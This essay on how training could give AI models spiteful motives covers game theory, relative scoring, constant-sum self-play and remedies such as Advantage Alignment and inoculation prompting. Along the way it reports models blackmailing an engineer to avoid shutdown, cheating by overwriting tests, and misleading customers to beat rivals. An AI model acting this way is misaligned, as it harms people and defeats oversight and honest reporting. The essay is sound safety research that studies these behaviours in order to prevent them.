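Tests can find a spiteful disposition only once a model has it, and developers would rather prevent it. Macé and colleagues describe four ways training might produce spite. It could work as a commitment, serve as a shortcut to a high score, come from imitating people, or result from faulty generalization. They argue mainly from game theory, but other researchers have since experimented with some of the kinds of training they worry about.

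### Four routes to spite

Spite works as a commitment if it makes opponents back down, as the herder's vengefulness did. Macé and colleagues think games like Chicken could favour it. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. Suppose both get 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. A selfish driver who is sure the other will keep going should swerve. A driver with an *a* below −1/4 should never swerve, because swerving in front of someone who keeps going is worth 1 + 4*a*, which is less than the 0 from a crash. A selfish opponent who knows this will swerve, so the spiteful driver gets 4.

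In a game of chicken, two spiteful drivers crash, so this kind of spite is most useful when it is rare. A model that trains against copies of itself always meets opponents as spiteful as it is, which should make training less likely to encourage spite. Spite also helps only if opponents know about it. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which selection doesn't favour preferences about others' payoffs if nobody can observe those preferences.

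When the best thing an agent can do in training is harm others, a spiteful agent will score well simply because it wants to harm them.

A model that learns from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it might imitate them. It could also learn spite from people who aren't spiteful. Negotiators often make what psychologists call the fixed-pie error, assuming that any gain for the other side is a loss for them. A model that copied them might learn to oppose whatever the other side wants.

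Faulty generalization could make punishment harsher than anyone intended. Suppose two agents learn to cooperate because each would respond to a single betrayal by never cooperating again, a strategy game theorists call grim trigger. If the threat works, neither agent betrays the other during training, so the punishment never happens. A threat to punish for just one round might have worked equally well, but training gives the agents no reason to switch to it. After release, one mistake by another agent could set off endless punishment. Macé and colleagues add that a desire to harm defectors may be simpler to learn than how to calculate the punishment needed to deter them.

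### Scoring an agent against its rivals

The shortcut is easiest to see when developers score agents against one another. Suppose *n* agents train together, and each one's score is

own payoff − (total of rivals' payoffs) / (*n* − 1)

which is its own payoff minus its rivals' average. Each point that a rival loses raises the agent's score by 1/(*n* − 1). In the simple model of spite, an agent that maximises this score has an *a* of −1/(*n* − 1) towards every rival. With two agents, that is −1, the weight of the competitive player. With 11 it is −0.1, the same as in Hamilton's small-group effect, where success is also relative.

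The table shows how an agent's score changes if it gives up 1 to make one rival lose 6.

| What the developer rewards | 2 agents | 5 agents | 11 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Own payoff minus rivals' average | +5 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Everyone's payoffs added together | −7 | −7 | −7 |

Relative scoring gives an agent little reason to attack one rival among many, but harming all rivals at once is as rewarding in a large group as in a small one. An agent that gives up 1 point to make every rival lose 6, perhaps by spoiling a resource they share, gains 5 points relative to each of them, however many there are.

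Macé and colleagues give the example of a contest in which only the agent with the highest score survives. In this contest, it matters whom an agent harms. An agent with 9 points can win by reducing the leader's score from 10 to 8, but gains nothing by reducing another agent's score from 3 to 1.

Relative scoring encourages harm only if an agent can affect the results it is compared with. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), the training method takes an agent's result in one game and subtracts its average result in other games from the same batch. The formula is almost the same as the one above, but the games are separate, so an agent can't improve its score by making the other results worse.

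Competition can also make models behave badly towards third parties. El and Zou (2025) found in *Moloch's Bargain* that optimising models to beat rivals for an audience's approval made them misaligned, even when they were instructed to stay truthful. A model that misleads customers to outsell a competitor may not be aiming to harm either.

### Games with a fixed total

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, *K*. If one player gets *x*, the other gets *K* − *x*, and the simple model becomes

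U = *x* + *a*(*K* − *x*) = (1 − *a*)*x* + *aK*

The last term is constant, so anyone with an *a* below 1 should make *x* as large as possible. Selfish, spiteful and even mildly altruistic players therefore make the same moves, like the buyers in Levine's market. We can't tell from a player's moves whether it wants to gain more or to harm its opponent.

Constant-sum games neither favour spite over selfishness nor discourage it, because both motives earn the same score. Which motive a model acquires has to depend on something else, such as what it learned earlier or which motive is easier to learn. Other tasks could discourage spite if it lowered the model's score. For example, a model scored on its own payoff loses a point whenever it chooses $4 for itself and $1 for another player over $5 each.

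Developers have good reasons to use constant-sum games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves, with one side's reward always the negative of the other's. One small model's average score on eight reasoning tests, mostly in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, compared with 39.7% when the same model was instead fine-tuned on 25,000 records of expert play. Self-play also supplies endless practice without anyone having to write problems. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes similar training for social games played in conversation, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss.

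Macé and colleagues suggest replacing such games with tasks that teach the same skills without rewarding harm. They would make an exception for safety methods that depend on competition, such as having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. The results from Liu and colleagues show how well a replacement would have to work before developers willingly gave up the games.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has studied whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games makes models spiteful. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* described this research as not yet published, and in early December 2026 its list of 140 research outputs still included no paper on it.

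The Cooperative AI Foundation gave the center £74,344 for related work. According to the foundation, the researchers wanted to know whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal such as spite during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour that fits the goal. The question is relevant to constant-sum games, where two motives can earn the same score and earlier training might determine which one the model acquires.

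To test whether earlier text affects what a model learns from constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, researchers could train one copy of a model on many accounts of spiteful players and another on many accounts of selfish ones. They could then train both copies on the same constant-sum games. Finally, they could tell each copy that only its own total counted and let it choose between $5 for each player and a split of $4 for itself and $1 for the other. If only the copy trained on accounts of spite took the $4, the earlier text would have made the difference.

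### What models have learned from games and cheating

The published experiments show models becoming selfish rather than spiteful. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) trained a model to maximize its earnings in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and it also became more selfish in tests it hadn't trained on, including the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another.

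A motive rewarded in one game can spread to other situations. But the dictator game can't distinguish spite from selfishness, because a spiteful player and a selfish one would both give nothing. To test for spite, Jiao and colleagues would have had to let the model pay to reduce the other player's money.

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three games in which players do best overall by cooperating. The models all became greedy with ordinary reinforcement learning. In one game, two players divided hats, books and balls, and each kind of item was worth 1 or 10 to each player. The models learned to demand as much as possible of everything, including items worth 1 to them and 10 to the other player.

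A player who takes such an item gains 1 and the other player loses 10, so anyone with an *a* below 0.1 would take it, including a purely selfish player. The training removed any sign of even slight concern for the other player. The models' choices look malicious, but they don't show that the models wanted to do harm.

Learning to cheat doesn't necessarily make a model malicious. In 2026, researchers trained the models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating, for example by overwriting the tests. Both learned to cheat and did so on some unfamiliar tasks, but they showed almost no broader misalignment, such as sabotage or helping malicious people. Fine-tuning on bad examples did produce emergent misalignment in both models, so they weren't immune to it.

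Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found that cheating did lead to wider misalignment. The results may differ because Anthropic's model had first read documents about ways to cheat, which may have linked cheating to a malicious character. The 2026 result is reassuring about reinforcement learning in general, but cheating on a programming test has no obvious victim. Training that repeatedly rewards a model for hurting another player might have a different effect.

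### Changing what training rewards

Macé and colleagues recommend choosing models by their own results rather than by how they compare with rivals. This removes the direct reward for harming a rival, but it makes no difference in a constant-sum game, where one player can gain only what the other loses. It doesn't prevent greed either, since Piche and colleagues' greedy models were scored only on their own payoffs.

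Developers could also reward agents for helping others. Piche and colleagues scored each agent on the sum of both players' payoffs, which corresponds to an *a* of 1. In a game where players exchanged messages and then divided coins, these agents earned the maximum possible when paired with each other, but greedy agents easily exploited them. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) reports that earlier AI agents trained to maximise a group's total reward often coped worse with unfamiliar social situations than agents trained to maximise their own.

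Piche and colleagues had more success with a method called Advantage Alignment. In simplified form, it reinforces an action according to

own advantage + *b* × *S* × opponent's advantage

where an "advantage" is how much better things turned out for a player than expected, and *b* is a positive constant. *S* adds up the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with more weight on recent ones. If those rounds went well, *S* is positive and training favours actions that help the opponent. If they went badly, *S* is negative and training favours actions that hurt the opponent.

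In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to copy their opponent's last move. In the coin game, one agent demanded all the coins after its partner did, then became generous again once its partner was generous. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against these agents, it learned to cooperate. But in the game with hats, books and balls, a single defection could lead to lasting retaliation, much like the grim trigger that Macé and colleagues worry about.

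In this formula, *b* × *S* plays the same role as *a* in the simple model, so the method rewards agents for caring about an opponent who has treated them well and for harming one who has treated them badly. The agents may have learned only that retaliation increases their reward. But a vengeful agent would also score well, so a developer who used this method to prevent exploitation should test the agents for revenge that can't deter anyone.

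Rewarding a model for good behaviour can improve it in other ways too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and usefulness, and its average score across all 53 was 9 percentage points higher. The difference was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the new model was significantly worse on 3.

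In another version, all the added conversations were about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, it avoided cheating on impossible programming tasks 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the ordinary model. A model trained on the original mix of conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests reported, so the benefit came from what the training rewarded and not just from the subjects it covered.

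This is the best evidence so far that rewarding a few good traits can improve others, but it doesn't show that the training would reduce spite. Across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.11, so a model that does well on one may do badly on another. A developer would still need to test for spite separately.

### Changing what a model learns from

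Macé and colleagues also suggest filtering spiteful behaviour out of the examples a model imitates, and telling the people who produce examples what to avoid. This works best when the spite is obvious. Someone who punishes a cheat to deter others may act exactly as a vengeful person would, and removing every example of punishment could leave a model unable to deter anyone. In Tice and colleagues' pretraining experiment, adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones, which is another reason not to rely on filtering alone.

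If developers can't avoid training on examples of a bad trait, they can try inoculation prompting. They add an instruction that asks for the trait during training, then remove it when people use the model. The Center on Long-Term Risk's summary of this research gives an example in which every training answer was in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included an instruction to always speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English after training. This is probably because the instruction already led the model to answer in Spanish, so training changed its general habits less.

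A developer could use the same method with constant-sum games by telling the model to try, in this game only, to leave its opponent with as little as possible. If the method worked, the model would learn to play well without becoming hostile elsewhere. The experiments the center describes mostly concern emergent misalignment and other traits, so nobody seems to have shown that the method works for spite.

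Inoculation prompting can leave a backdoor, because instructions similar to the one used in training may still bring out the unwanted trait. The method can also weaken traits that the developer wanted. The center's researchers reduced both problems by training on clearly safe examples with a variety of ordinary prompts. Making 5% of the examples safe ones was enough when these were repeated until they made up a quarter of the training.

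Developers can use persona vectors, the patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits, to discourage an unwanted trait without giving the model an instruction. In preventative steering, they artificially strengthen the trait's pattern during training and stop afterwards. Because the steering already supplies the trait, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. But a vector for "evil" might not capture vengefulness in a model that is otherwise polite and honest. Developers would need a separate vector for each disposition, and would have to check that the one for spite affected the model's willingness to accept a loss to harm someone, and not just how rudely it spoke.

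Anthropic has tried to change what its models expect of AI characters. In earlier tests set in fictional companies, models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude treated these tests as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems do in science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in one such scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

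Researchers trained models on invented documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, along with stories about AI systems that behave well. The models' rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This suggests that good examples can counteract harmful patterns learned from fiction. But the models used blackmail as a means to an end, so the result doesn't show that this training would reduce spite.

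### Would an AI without spite be easy to exploit?

If spite wins concessions, an AI without it may get worse deals. Macé and colleagues accept that a misaligned AI might offer less to an aligned one that seemed unlikely to fight. They expect the effect to be small, because other agents may not know how spiteful an AI is or may already have committed to a strategy. They also think efforts to prevent spite matter most if alignment has failed, when people have little reason to want the AI to bargain well.

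Removing an AI's spite can weaken its position only if other agents can tell whether it is spiteful. If they can inspect its code or training, spite could win it concessions that it wouldn't otherwise get. The objection would therefore become stronger if AI systems became more transparent to one another.

An AI doesn't always need spite to resist exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma, self-interest is enough, because defecting is the best reply to a defector. The herder's situation is harder because he loses more by retaliating than he gains. An AI without spite would need another way to make its threat believable in that situation, such as a published rule that it can't change. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that people can't.

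A rule could also limit the punishment and set when it ends, whereas an agent that wants others harmed has a reason to go further. Macé and colleagues think it fairly clear that AI systems should punish only to deter, but they admit it may be hard to decide which punishments are appropriate. The Cooperative AI Foundation treats the question as less settled and has invited research on whether tendencies such as vengefulness or spite are ever desirable in AI.

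### Is training like bringing up a child?

Whether advice about raising children applies to AI depends on whether it works for the same reason in both. Such advice includes the claims that bad influences do the most damage early, that warmth works better than harshness, and that explaining works better than punishing.

Macé and colleagues describe two ways training might work. If training is highly path-dependent, motives that a model picks up early could become its final goals, so a small early change could have a lasting effect. If it isn't, the result depends only on what training rewards and what kinds of motives the model learns most easily, and early influences will fade.

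Children and models probably have some mechanism in common, because what any learner already believes affects how it interprets new examples. A child who expects hostility may take a bump in the corridor as an attack, and a model that has read mostly about treacherous AI may make the AI treacherous when it continues a story about one. But this doesn't show that models have a sensitive period like those in some parts of child development. Researchers could test for one by training two copies of a model on the same documents, one early and the other late, and comparing them after the same further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness, but that doesn't show whether they would last through heavy training to beat rivals.

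**Warmth and harshness.** Children of warm parents tend to be less callous, perhaps partly because warmth makes them feel secure or gives them kindness to copy. A developer who gives high scores isn't being warm in this sense. Some training methods, such as the one Piche and colleagues use with games, subtract from each attempt's score the average score of the other attempts. If a model's three attempts at a task score 0, 1 and 2, the results are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. If a harsher developer takes 10 points off every attempt, the results are the same, so the model learns the same thing. Low scores therefore only resemble harsh parenting, at least in this kind of training.

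However, warmth in the training documents could matter. Marks and colleagues worry that a model might portray the Assistant as resentful if the Assistant seems to have been mistreated. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 stories in which characters showed good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. A character that takes insults calmly should also be less likely to want revenge, though these tests didn't measure that. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind AI might have worked equally well. If the characters' mental health did make the difference, the model was learning how a secure character behaves, which doesn't require the model to feel secure.

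Psychologists who study discipline have long argued that children learn more from hearing why an action hurts someone than from punishment alone. Kutasov and colleagues compared different kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4, some with reasons and some without, by testing whether the model would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
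|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more explanation of the AI's values | About 3% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last kind of training is the most impressive because it was the least like the tests. In its examples, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. It also used about a tenth as much text as the two kinds above it. Training on situations close to the tests did little to reduce other kinds of misbehaviour. It may have taught the model what to do in those situations but not why.

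The analogy seems to hold here because children and AI models can both draw different lessons from the same experience. A child punished for hitting his sister could learn that hitting is wrong, or only that he shouldn't do it when a parent is watching. A model trained on an example of an AI passing up a chance to blackmail someone could learn that the AI cares about people, or that it didn't notice the chance. Explaining the reason for the punishment or the restraint rules out some of these interpretations. An example of someone choosing not to take revenge should also teach more if it explains that hurting the offender has no value in itself.

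But the experiment didn't compare explanation with punishment, since none of these versions penalised the model for misbehaving. The quality of the explanation also mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's stated values, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra training. A model can also learn to write good reasons without acting on them, so a developer who taught a model why revenge is wrong would still have to test whether it took revenge.
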